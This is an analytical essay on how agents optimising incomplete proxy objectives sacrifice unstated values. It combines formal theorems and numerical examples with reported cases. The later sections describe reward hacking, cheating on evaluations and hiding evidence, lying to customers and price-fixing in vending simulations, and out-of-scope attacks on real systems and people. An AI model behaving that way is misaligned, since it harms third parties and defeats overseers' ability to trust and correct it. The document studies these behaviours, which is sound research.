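The proof is short. Suppose the agent has stopped in a state where some unmentioned value is still above its lower bound. The agent could reduce that value slightly without changing the proxy, which would free a little of the budget to use on a value the proxy includes. This would raise the proxy, so the agent had not yet maximized it. The agent can therefore stop only when every unmentioned value is at its lower bound.

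Theorem 1 replaces Russell's "often" with "always", but only by assumption. The previous section left open whether a capable agent's best plans tend to give up unmentioned values. In this model they must, because *C* rises with every value, so cutting any one always frees something the agent can use. The published NeurIPS reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) include a complaint that these assumptions "are doing a lot of work" and that a casual reader could easily miss this.

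The assumption fails when an unmentioned value helps produce one that the proxy includes. If a dirtier river makes drinking water more expensive to treat, an agent that counts only savings has a reason to keep the river clean. Many things people care about are useful in this way, at least to a point. Healthy workers produce more, and customers who trust a firm come back. An agent might protect such things without being told to, until it finds a way to get the same results without them.

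Theorem 1 also doesn't show that the principal loses anything. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that the final state "may not even be suboptimal". If the lowest level a value can reach is still quite comfortable for the principal, they may be happy for the agent to trade away everything above that level.

### When the loss has no limit

Under Theorem 2, the principal's loss can be arbitrarily large when, for every number *u*, the set of states with *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 and *U*(*s*) ≥ *u* is compact. A compact set includes its boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. Loosely, if the world keeps changing in any one direction, it eventually either violates the constraint *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 or has *U*(*s*) below *u*. The condition doesn't include the lower bounds, which come in separately.

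According to the theorem, the condition holds if and only if, for every utility level *u*, every proxy, and every value *k* that the proxy omits, there is a number *B* such that optimising the proxy brings the principal's utility down to *u* or lower whenever *b*ₖ is below *B*. (If the proxy fluctuates on its way up, utility may recover temporarily but keeps falling back to that level.) Since *u* can be any number, the principal can lose any amount, as long as at least one omitted value can fall far enough.

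This is because the feasible states with utility of at least *u* form a compact set, so one of them has the highest proxy score in the set. From that state, the agent can reduce the unmentioned value *k* and use the freed resources to increase a value the proxy includes, provided the lower bound leaves room for the cut. The new state has a higher proxy score than any state in the set, so the agent ends up outside the set, where utility is below *u*. Conversely, if the condition fails, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can construct a proxy that the agent could increase as far as possible while utility keeps returning to at least *u*.

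They also describe circumstances in which the condition holds. They define a value's sensitivity as the rate at which utility rises with that value, divided by the rate at which its cost rises. This is roughly the utility that one more unit of the budget would buy. The condition holds if each value's sensitivity keeps falling towards zero as that value increases, given two technical assumptions: utility and cost are sums of separate terms for each value, and a unit of any value always costs at least some fixed amount. Sensitivity falls when extra units bring less benefit, cost more to produce, or both. The agent's first trade-offs may then be worthwhile, but later ones sacrifice increasing amounts for smaller gains.

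The condition can fail when trade-off rates are constant, as in the weighted sums used for the waterworks. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth gives an example with two values, *x* and *y*, where *x* + *y* can be at most 5 and utility is *x* + 2*y*. If the agent counts only *y*, it gives up one unit of *x* for each unit of *y* it gains. Each trade raises the principal's utility by 1, and the agent can keep trading forever. If it counted only *x*, each trade would instead lower the principal's utility by 1, also forever. With constant rates, an omission may therefore do no harm if the designers happened to include the value that yields the most utility per unit.

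### Where capability enters the model

Nothing in the model directly represents how capable the agent is, and the agent in Theorems 1 and 2 always optimises completely eventually. Marklund and colleagues' model includes a parameter for optimisation pressure, and they reduce it to tighten the constraints on the agent.

But the lower bounds can reflect an agent's capability, if each bound is read as the lowest level to which that particular agent could bring a value. This is an interpretation, since Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell treat the bounds as fixed features of the world, but it fits the earlier examples well. A power company could barely reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere, so its lower bound for oxygen is close to today's level. The bound is far lower for Russell's machine that reworks the chemistry of the oceans. On this reading, Theorem 2 implies that, when its condition holds, for any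 loss the principal might suffer, an agent with an incomplete proxy would cause that loss if it were capable enough.

Another of Neth's examples shows how the loss grows with reach. The principal cares about happiness, *x*, and beauty, *y*, and utility is *x* + *y*. A state is feasible if 2ˣ + 2ʸ is at most 20. The best feasible state has both at about 3.32, for a utility of 6.64. The agent counts only happiness, perhaps because beauty is hard to measure. Neth sets the lower bound on *y* at 0, and the other rows of this table apply his formula to different bounds:

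| Lowest *y* the agent can reach | Final *x* | Principal's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −5 | 4.32 | −0.68 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |

When the bound falls from 0 to −5, the agent gains about 0.07 units of happiness and the principal loses 4.93 units of utility. Happiness stays below 4.33 however low beauty goes, so the agent gives up unlimited amounts of beauty for almost no extra happiness. The table also shows what *B* means in Theorem 2. Utility ends up below 6 if the agent can bring *y* below 2, below 4 if it can bring *y* below about −0.26, and below −100 if it can bring *y* below about −104.

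Whether the principal ends up worse off for using the agent depends on the starting state. When the agent can lower *y* only to 0, a principal who starts at (2, 2) gains 0.25, going from a utility of 4 to 4.25, while one who starts at (3, 3) with a utility of 6 loses 1.75. If the agent can lower *y* to −5, the first principal loses 4.68 and the second loses 6.68.

A more capable agent may also have a larger effective budget, because a better planner gets more out of the same resources. Suppose the limit in this example rises from 20 to 100 while the bound on *y* stays at 0. The agent then brings happiness to 6.63, and the principal who started at (3, 3) comes out ahead, although beauty is at its minimum. But the best feasible state is now worth 11.29, so the gap between what the principal gets and what a fully informed agent would deliver has grown from 2.40 to 4.66. If the agent can also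 push *y* down to −5, utility falls to 1.64. So a principal who compares results only with the past could be satisfied with an agent even as the loss from its incomplete value model grows, until the agent also becomes able to push *y* far enough down.

### Weaker conditions for a worse outcome

Neth thinks compactness is the wrong condition, partly because it is too weak to show that the principal will lose. It holds in the example with happiness and beauty, yet the principal who starts at (2, 2) gains when the bound is 0. Theorem 2 shows only that the principal would lose if the bounds were low enough, and they may not be.

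The other reason is that compactness is too strong, because it rules out any utility function with a worst possible level. If utility can never fall below some number, then every state that satisfies the budget is worth at least that number, and those states stretch out to infinity. But an agent can obviously make things worse even if there is a limit to how bad they can get. Neth replaces *x* + *y* with a function that rises with it but always stays between 0 and 1:

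1 / (1 + *e*^−(*x* + *y*)).

This ranks every state as before, so the best state and the agent's choice are unchanged. Compactness fails anyway. The start at (3, 3) now has a utility of 0.998, and the agent's final state has a utility of 0.986 with the bound at 0 and 0.336 with the bound at −5. The principal would object to the last result just as much as before, but the loss can never exceed 1. Neth adds that there are independent reasons to avoid unbounded utility functions, since they cause trouble for decisions under uncertainty.

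He proposes two replacements. Minimal Balance requires that, in every feasible state where true utility is highest, at least one unmentioned value is above its minimum. By Theorem 1, the unmentioned values all end at their minimum, so the agent's final state can't be one of the best. This assumes very little about the principal's preferences, since there only has to be a best feasible state and the principal doesn't have to be able to rank the others. But the conclusion is also modest, because the principal at (2, 2) satisfies Minimal Balance and still gains from the agent's work.

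Actual Balance requires that some unmentioned value starts above its minimum, and that every feasible state with that value at its minimum is worse for the principal than the starting state. Together with Theorem 1, this implies that an agent that settles on a final state will leave the principal worse off than if it had done nothing. For this result, the principal has to be able to rank states, though not necessarily all of them, and doesn't have to quantify how much better one is than another.

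This conclusion follows almost immediately from Theorem 1, so the argument depends on whether Actual Balance is true. Neth supports it with the example of an academic department that measures its success by the number of papers it publishes. The department may do well to accept slightly less significant papers in return for many more of them, but no number of papers would make up for every paper having minimal significance. The condition is easy to accept for breathable air but harder to accept for the look of one street. However, it has to hold for only one of the values the proxy omits, and a principal with hundreds of omitted values probably has at least one for which it does.

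Actual Balance also depends on what the agent can do. With the budget at 20 and the bound at 0, the condition holds for a start at (3, 3) and fails for a start at (2, 2). Lowering the bound to −5 makes it hold for both starts, while raising the budget to 100 with the bound at 0 makes it fail for both. If bounds represent the agent's reach, the condition becomes more likely to hold as the agent gets better at depleting things and less likely as it gets better at producing them.

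Neth distinguishes two measures of the damage. Ideal proxy loss is the utility of the best feasible state minus the utility of the agent's final state, and actual proxy loss is the utility of the starting state minus that of the final state. For the start at (3, 3) with the bound at 0, the ideal loss is 2.40 and the actual loss is 1.75. For the start at (2, 2), they are 2.40 and −0.25. The ideal loss is the most utility it would be worth giving up to discover the principal's true utility function and have the agent maximise that instead. In the waterworks example, the same kind of calculation showed that finding out the town's weight on the river was worth at most 3.2 on average.

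These results all concern the long run. Theorem 1 describes where the agent ends up but sets no limit on how long that takes. Raising the proxy may also raise true utility for a while, so an agent that stops or is switched off early may do only good. Neth admits that predicting short-run failure would require stronger assumptions about the agent's route. He still thinks the long-run results are important, because people can't reasonably hope that they will all be dead before a proxy fails.

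One reason for leaving values out also becomes weaker in the long run. In the wastewater case near Zürich, analysts could drop a third of the objectives partly because options that did well on one tended to do well on others. Designers often rely on such correlations when they choose a proxy. However, Theorem 1 requires only that the proxy rises with the things it counts. It therefore applies even if the principal cares only about *x* and the agent counts only *y*, chosen because it has usually risen with *x*. Once the agent has reduced *x* to its minimum to increase *y*, the two are no longer correlated.

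### Counting every value at the wrong rates

If the designers put every value in the objective, Theorems 1 and 2 no longer apply, because the proxy omits nothing. Yudkowsky's thought experiments about fragile values don't apply either, because the agent in each of them lacks a value altogether. The agent may still trade values off against each other at the wrong rates. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask how much harm that can do.

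Cross and colleagues study what they call tradeoff proxies, which rise with every value the principal cares about but may weigh the values differently. If the principal's utility is 2*a* + *b*, the agent's might be *a* + 2*b*. Such an agent ends up on the Pareto frontier, the set of states where no value can be increased without reducing another. But the frontier may include states the principal thinks are terrible. If each value has an upper and a lower limit, they prove that some tradeoff proxy is guaranteed to reduce the principal's utility to *η* or lower if and only if the frontier contains a state worth *η* or less to the principal. The frontier state that is worst for the principal is the best possible state under some other set of trade-off rates.

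They illustrate this with an agent that runs a restaurant's kitchen. It has a budget for ingredients and cares about how many meals it serves and how satisfied the customers are. Both matter to the owners, and the agent has accurate data on both. If it buys better ingredients, customers like the meals more, but it can't serve as many. At one end of the frontier, the agent serves as many meals as possible and satisfaction is at its lowest. Some objectives increase with satisfaction and still reach their highest value there. An agent with such an objective would make customers happier if it could still serve as many meals, but it would never serve fewer meals to do so.

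In the example with happiness and beauty, giving beauty roughly the right weight prevents most of the loss from ignoring it. If the agent wrongly gives happiness twice the weight of beauty, it still chooses a state worth 6.47 to the principal, only 0.17 less than the best. At ten times the weight, the state is worth 5.05. The agent reduces beauty to 0 only if it gives happiness at least 19 times the weight, and the principal then gets 4.25, the same as if the agent had ignored beauty.

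That is because the frontier curves, so each further unit of happiness requires giving up more beauty than the last. Where the frontier is straight, a small error can send the agent to one end of it. Suppose *x* + *y* can be at most 5, the principal's utility is *x* + 1.1*y*, and the agent swaps the weights and maximises 1.1*x* + *y*. Because the agent gives *x* the larger weight, it converts as much *y* as it can into *x*, and the principal loses 0.1 for each unit converted. Starting from *x* = 0 and *y* = 5, the principal loses 0.5 if *y* can't go below 0, but 100.5 if the agent can push it down to −1,000. The agent's weights are equally wrong in both cases, so the extra loss of 100 comes entirely from how far it can lower *y*.

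An agent that counts every value will rarely produce the worst possible outcome. Cross and colleagues show that this could happen only if some feasible state is better on at least one value and worse on at least one other when compared with each of the other feasible states. The restaurant could always do worse than serving bad food to as many people as possible, for example by serving equally bad food to fewer people. Cross and colleagues describe feasible regions that contain such a state as possible "but not terribly natural".

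In a simpler model, the agent's scores match people's scores for all but a small share of the world's states. Suppose two trains approach a junction with two switches, which gives four possible settings. People most want both trains to go straight on and least want both to turn, because the trains would crash. An agent might agree with people on the other three settings but give the crash the highest score, and so choose it. If people consider no state perfect, the only way to rule this out is to require agreement on every state. The more options an agent has, the less a given rate of agreement guarantees. A junction with ten switches would have 1,024 settings, so an agent could agree with people on 99.9% of them and still pick the worst one.

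These theorems prove that some proxies that pass a test are harmful, but don't estimate how likely training is to produce one. An agent that shares people's values except that it favours one particular train crash seems contrived, and Cross and colleagues admit that their proofs rely on some unnatural proxies. To estimate the probability, they would have to assume how likely training is to produce each proxy. A natural assumption is that simpler proxies are more likely, but the estimate can then be almost anything, depending on how one measures simplicity. Cross and colleagues still favour designs that limit how hard the agent optimises, such as quantilizers, which choose at random from a top fraction of the available actions.

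### What a sufficient value model contains

A list of the principal's values doesn't always have to be complete. It can leave out a value if the agent can barely affect it, or if its lowest reachable level is still acceptable. It has to include any value the agent could lower so far that the loss would outweigh whatever it gains elsewhere, so the list must include more values as the agent becomes able to affect more.

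The model also needs trade-off rates, and these have to be more accurate where the frontier is nearly straight and the agent can move a long way along it. A rate that is right today may be badly wrong after the agent has changed things. Suppose the town would give up 2 units of savings per unit of river quality while the river is healthy, but 50 per unit once quality has fallen by 10 and the fish start to die. An agent that has learned only the first rate considers a plan that saves 100 and lowers quality by 20. It values the plan at 100 − 40 = 60. But the town values the first 10 units of lost quality at 20 and the next 10 at 500, so the plan is really worth 100 − 20 − 500 = −420. The agent makes this mistake even though it took the river into account and knew the right rate for small changes. A capable agent needs to know how the rates change as a value becomes scarce, and people may have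 little experience of the levels at which the change matters most.

Setting a minimum acceptable level for each value can prevent some of the loss with less information. In the example with happiness and beauty, an agent that counts only happiness but must keep beauty at 3 or above reaches a utility of 6.58, which is 0.06 below the best, without knowing any trade-off rate. More generally, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if an agent could hold every unmentioned value at its present level, and its proxy weighed the other values correctly, any gain in the proxy would be an equal gain for the principal. The agent would still have to recognise and measure the unmentioned values, which is difficult when nobody has told it what they are.

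Using minimum levels also loses the principal more utility as the agent becomes more productive. With the budget at 100, an agent that keeps beauty at exactly 3 brings the principal's utility to 9.52, while the best feasible state would bring it to 11.29. By not telling the agent how much beauty is worth, the principal now loses 1.76, about thirty times as much as before.

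## What AI agents have done when they found unexpected options

The theorems about proxies describe agents that optimise without limit. Real agents stop optimising much sooner, and many now work from written instructions rather than a formula. Researchers have tested what real agents do when they find an option that nobody planned for, both with small neural networks that steer simulated cars and with language models that break into computer networks.

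Three facts about each case affect how much an agent has to know. The first is which value the instruction left out. The second is whether the agent didn't know about that value or knew and disregarded it, since a fuller model of the principal's values helps only an agent that didn't know. The third is whether the value was specific to the principal or shared by nearly everyone, because designers can supply a common norm without learning anything about a particular person.

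### Small agents trained on a simplified objective

Researchers had often seen agents exploit flaws in their objectives, but had rarely studied the problem systematically before *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested how it varies with an agent's capability. The study used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to earn more of a numerical reward. Pan and colleagues trained agents in four simulations: motorway traffic, a government's response to Covid, insulin doses for a diabetic patient and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained the agents on nine proxy rewards across these tasks, then scored them on a true reward that played no part in training.

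The researchers mainly varied the size of the agents' neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000. For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the networks grew. For four of those five, it fell suddenly because the agent switched to a different kind of plan once its network reached a certain size.

In one traffic task, the designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed as a proxy. Smaller networks learned to merge a car onto the motorway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks learned to stop the car on the slip road and leave it there. This raised the average speed because the many cars on the motorway no longer had to brake. It also raised the average journey time because the stopped car never finished its journey. All the networks controlled only the car's acceleration, so the smaller ones could also have stopped it, but only the larger ones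 learned to.

Pan and colleagues tried other ways of making an agent more capable. When they let the agent control acceleration more precisely, its proxy score stayed about the same and the true reward fell. More Covid testing, which gave the simulated government better information, had a similar but smaller effect. The extra capability barely improved these agents' performance on their own objective but still made the results worse for the designers, as one would expect if an agent is indifferent to whatever its objective omits.

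The type of error in the proxy seems to have mattered. Four of the nine proxies included the right values at the wrong weights, and only one of these did worse as the networks grew. The other five replaced a value, dropped it or measured it in only part of the system, and four of these did worse. This fits the theoretical result that wrong weights often do less damage than omissions. But nine cases are very few, and one of the apparently harmless proxies, which gave too little weight to smooth movement in Riverraid, lowered the true reward when Pan and colleagues trained the agent for longer.

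These agents lacked the values they sacrificed. They had learned only from the proxy and could not find out that anyone minded waiting on a slip road. Nearly everyone would mind that, but the insulin case involves a value that differs between principals. The agent there minimised medical risk, and larger networks did this better by giving more insulin. Pan and colleagues compared the price of insulin, $0.32 a unit, with the $1,350 cost of an emergency visit and found that the larger network's treatment cost more overall. A wealthy patient might be glad to pay for the lower risk, while a poorer one might prefer the cheaper treatment. An agent can't tell which treatment its patient would prefer without asking or being told.

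Greater capability was sometimes good for the designers as well. One Riverraid proxy rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks steered better, lived longer and scored more points as they passed checkpoints. (Some agents instead found a bug that kept the plane at the start of the level, where nothing could hit it.)

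Pan and colleagues expected such exploitation to become more pronounced as developers trained larger models, and it has continued. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of AI models' cyber capabilities.

### Telling missing information from disregard

The agents in these later tests are language models trained on large amounts of human writing. They can usually identify what people would object to, so when they act against a value, it is no longer obvious that they lack it.

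In the waterworks example, an agent that has never heard that the town cares about its river lacks the value. An agent that knows the town gives the river a weight of 10 and that plan C will dirty the water, but picks C anyway, disregards the value. A third agent might know the weight but not the plan's effect, so its value model is fine but its knowledge of the world is incomplete. To tell these cases apart, researchers can supply the missing information and see whether the choice changes. The test isn't perfect, because telling an agent that "the town cares about the river" also hints at what it should do.

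A case in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* comes closest to one in which the agent lacked a fact about one principal. In November 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described how Opus 4.5 had handled a task in τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations. According to The Decoder, a distressed customer wanted to move a flight booked on a Basic Economy ticket. The airline's policy didn't allow changes to such tickets, so the benchmark's designers expected the agent to refuse. But the policy let any passenger move to a better cabin, and passengers in better cabins could change their flights. Opus 4.5 proposed that the customer upgrade first and then change the flight.

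The written policy did not state that the airline wanted to stop these passengers from changing flights by any means. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, quotes Anthropic's technical report on the model, which says that the behaviour seemed to come from empathy with people in difficulty. Opus 4.5 also found a second way round the rule, by cancelling and rebooking. It stopped using both workarounds when the policy stated its intent to prevent every path to a change. The agent therefore behaved as if it had lacked this information, but it may instead have guessed the airline's intent and sided with the customer until the wording was unambiguous. A real airline might not mind the workaround that involves an upgrade, since the customer pays for it.

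Anthropic later used a similar method to investigate much more serious incidents. In several security exercises, its models were supposed to attack fictional targets on a simulated network. They were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected, and they attacked real organisations. Anthropic restarted the models from points in the original transcripts, with some of the evidence changed, to see whether they would do the same.

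Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. The company had the same name as the fictional target and was reachable from the exercise network. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead significantly less often. It had lacked this information about permission, but Anthropic calls its conduct reckless because it had hardly tried to check.

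Claude Mythos 5 responded differently. It had published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, while repeatedly reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. Clearer evidence that they were real made it more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed the same computer output, one piece at a time and without the history of the task, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Mythos 5 could evidently recognize real systems, but it did so less reliably when that would have meant giving up. That is closer to disregard than to ignorance, even if the model never reasoned that harm to outsiders didn't matter.

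### Options that pay

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated businesses, gives each model $500 and a vending machine to run for a simulated year. Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes the instruction, which begins "Do whatever it takes to maximize your bank account balance". Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 ended with about $8,000 on average over five runs, compared with just under $5,500 for the previous record holder, Gemini 3 Pro.

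Opus 4.6 made some of this money in ways most shop owners would not want anyone to use on their behalf. According to Inc., Andon Labs found that the model had colluded on prices, lied to suppliers about exclusivity, exploited a desperate competitor and lied to customers about refunds. In one case it offered a customer a $3.50 refund, then decided not to pay it.

The instruction didn't mention honesty or fair competition, and an agent could reasonably read "whatever it takes" as permission to ignore these values. The test is therefore a poor guide to what Opus 4.6 would do for an owner who simply asked for a good profit.

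Results from later Claude models in the same tests show that the agents had the relevant norm. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often than its predecessors, and Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* quotes its reasoning as evidence that it was well aware of what it was doing. It no longer lied about refunds or used supplies to control a rival's prices. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that deceptive and power-seeking tactics returned with the next model, Claude Fable 5, which formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. In a business test that Anthropic describes, Fable 5 found reasons to fix prices after calling the practice unethical.

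Opus 4.8 also earned less than earlier models. Its honesty may have reduced its earnings, but Andon Labs points to memory compression as another possible cause. At its highest effort setting, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7, so it had to compress its memory of earlier events more than twice as often. However, the most profitable result so far did involve misconduct. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 reached a record average of $11,182 while inventing supplier bids, breaking agreements with rivals and ignoring complaints that called for refunds.

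Scoring the same runs with and without forbidden options makes it easier to see how much an agent gains from them. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, did this in June 2026 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, obtained hidden tests and also source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same software.

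| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Cheating thus multiplies the estimate by more than twenty. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as robust, and 270 hours is far beyond what its tasks can measure. The middle estimate is so uncertain because METR has no data for several of the long tasks once it leaves out the cheating, which means that every attempt at those tasks that METR could have used involved cheating. On its hardest tasks, this agent regularly settled on plans that its principal had ruled out or would have ruled out.

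GPT-5.6 Sol probably knew that testers don't want models to cheat. METR reports that the model also concealed misbehaviour, and that it had tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence in incidents inside OpenAI. An agent has little reason to hide something if it thinks nobody will object. But the incidents inside OpenAI were not part of METR's test, and METR adds that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

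### Attacks that nobody asked for

Newer models find options that older ones miss. AISI built a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberate way in, then told several OpenAI models to take control of part of it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human defenders were watching the network. A mistake in the network's set-up also let the models reach protected systems more directly than AISI had intended. Because AISI asked for the attack, the test shows how much the range of options grew between models, but not how they handle values that a principal hasn't mentioned.

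In July 2026, during a test with live internet access, some agents went beyond what AISI had asked for and acted against real people and organisations. AISI reviewed 122 runs and found 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of them. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, most of them in one sustained line of activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol took 2. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it, but the attempt failed.

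According to OpenAI, the instructions listed the networks that the agents could attack and named several systems that were off limits, but didn't explain how the agents could and couldn't use the internet. AISI regards this omission as a possible contributing cause. It could explain why an agent misjudged which websites it was free to use, but much less plausibly why an agent deceived a stranger.

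AISI then restarted Mythos 5 with a summary of its work so far, edited to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The rate of attacks did not fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. When researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the attack would be harmful, it agreed that it would be, and then proceeded. It wrongly concluded that real targets were simulated, but never the reverse. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that in Anthropic's own replays, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. This is the clearest case of disregard on record, because the model had been told that the target was real and could say why the attack was wrong.

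AISI has also compared OpenAI's models in a full simulation, where no attack could reach a real system. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the share of runs in which each model completed an attack on outside software that nobody had requested:

| Model | Runs with a completed attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
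| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |

AISI had turned off the filters that would normally block such attacks. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack. The model sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope but took it anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*.

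These percentages depend on both willingness and ability, since they exclude attacks that a model tried but failed to complete. The models may also have noticed that they were in a simulation, which AISI considers the main limitation of its results. This makes it hard to say how GPT-6 Astra would treat a real developer.

### Whether more capable models respect unstated wishes better

More capable models might be better at working out what people would object to, since they should understand people better, and several results are consistent with this. After its agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a hard or impossible task goes beyond its assigned scope. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48.2% of cases without its production safeguards and that GPT-6 Astra never did. AISI ranked the same two models in the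 opposite order. OpenAI wrote its test with a known incident in mind and may have trained GPT-6 Astra to avoid that kind of failure, while AISI's simulation drew on other incidents. This may explain the difference, but neither test alone is enough to show whether GPT-6 Astra respects limits better than its predecessor.

Anthropic also found improvement in a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. Anthropic also reports that biased reasoning has generally decreased across its released models, and its experiments suggest that added alignment training caused some of the decrease. The improvement may therefore come more from what developers trained the models to do than from greater capability.

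Comparisons between models of the same generation support the same reading. Anthropic's internal research model was roughly as capable as Mythos 5 and also mistook the real internet for a simulation. It stopped when it realised its targets were real, but it carried on in most replays, so stopping may have been luck. AISI found more motivated reasoning in Mythos 5 than in Anthropic's less capable models.

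In AISI's simulation, GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, which GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. Nobody had told it to ask, which suggests it had recognised that its principal might want to make the decision. It received an automatic reply to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval even after noting that the reply was probably automated. GPT-6 Astra was the most capable of the three models and may have been the best at spotting an unstated wish, but it was still the most likely to act against that wish.

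An agent's apparent good behaviour can also be misleading. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI considers GPT-6 Astra better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, but also found that the new model has more control over what appears in its written reasoning. Researchers rely heavily on that reasoning to tell whether an agent misunderstood an instruction or ignored it. GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct was easy to see, but METR cautions that if later models show much less of it, they may have learned to avoid detection.

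### Common norms and one principal's preferences

| Case | What the instruction left out | What the agent knew | Who holds the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging cars | The stopped passengers' time | Only the proxy | Nearly everyone |
| Insulin doses | The cost of treatment | Only the proxy | Some patients more than others |
| Opus 4.5, airline ticket | The aim of blocking every route to a change | Perhaps not the full intent | This airline |
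| Claude models, vending machine | Honesty and fair competition | The norm, at least in some cases | Nearly everyone |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, coding tasks | Some of the ways to cheat | Probably that testers object | Anyone who sets a test |
| Opus 4.7, real company | Which systems were in scope | That the target was real | Nearly everyone |
| Mythos 5, software project | How to use the internet | That the attack was harmful | Nearly everyone |
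| GPT-6 Astra, simulation | In some runs, the exact scope | Sometimes that it was out of scope | Nearly everyone |

In each case, an agent had an option that its principal hadn't planned for, and that option made the choice depend on a value that would not otherwise have mattered. An airline agent that sees only "refuse" and "break the rule," for example, doesn't need to know why the rule exists. The record supports this part of the argument about growing capability better than the rest.

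The evidence gives much less support to the claim that agents need ever more detailed models of their principals. An agent doesn't have to study AISI's preferences to learn that AISI doesn't want it to deceive strangers. That norm fits in one sentence, and Mythos 5 could state it without a model of AISI in particular, but gave it too little weight when the task was at stake. The same few values also recur as the models improve. The highest balance in Andon Labs' simulations rose by thousands of dollars between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5, and the models still sacrificed honesty, fair dealing with rivals and customers' refunds. If greater capability kept making new values relevant, that list would probably have grown.

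Some decisions depend on the principal's values even when common norms apply. Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competitor had quoted a lower price. Some owners would call that a lie and others would call it ordinary bargaining, and an agent that knew only that honesty matters couldn't tell which view its owner held. The agent would need to know the rate at which its owner would trade honesty for a lower price, even though everyone values honesty.

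In the insulin and airline cases, an agent couldn't infer the principal's preferences from general knowledge of human norms, but one more fact about the principal would have been enough. Such cases are probably more common than the published record suggests, because evaluators look for conduct that any reader would recognise as wrong and need an agreed answer to score a test. If an agent's redesign of a town's waterworks spoiled a view that only the residents cared about, no monitor would flag it and no laboratory would issue an incident report. To find such losses, researchers would need to ask principals to judge the results themselves, and then compare those judgements as the agents' options widened.

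## Restricting what the agent can do

The agents in these cases found options their principals hadn't planned for, so an obvious reply is to remove such options. If an agent can carry out only a few plans, and those plans differ in only a few respects, it needs a view on only those respects, however intelligent it is.

The waterworks example supports this up to a point. An agent limited to plans A, B and D doesn't need to know how much the town values the river, because none of those plans affects it. But whether a restriction makes the agent safer depends on which plans it removes. If C is also available and the town then rules out D, the agent has fewer plans but needs to know how much the town values the river to choose between B and C.

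### When a simplified objective is safe

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when an agent that improves on its proxy could make things worse for its designers. They compare policies, which are rules that give the probability of each action in each situation. A reward function gives each policy π an expected total reward, *J*(π). Two reward functions are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains a π and a π′ such that

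*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′).

Suppose *J*₁ scores policies by the proxy reward and *J*₂ scores them by the designers' true reward. If an agent switches from a policy π to a policy π′ with a higher *J*₁ but a lower *J*₂, it raises its own score and leaves the designers worse off. If the set of available policies contains no such pair, the two reward functions are unhackable on that set.

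A proxy that ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does is unhackable, and so is a trivial proxy, which gives every policy the same score. Neither helps a designer who wants a smaller value model, but a non-trivial simplification can. It ties some policies that the true reward ranks apart, while keeping all the true reward's ties and never reversing its ranking.

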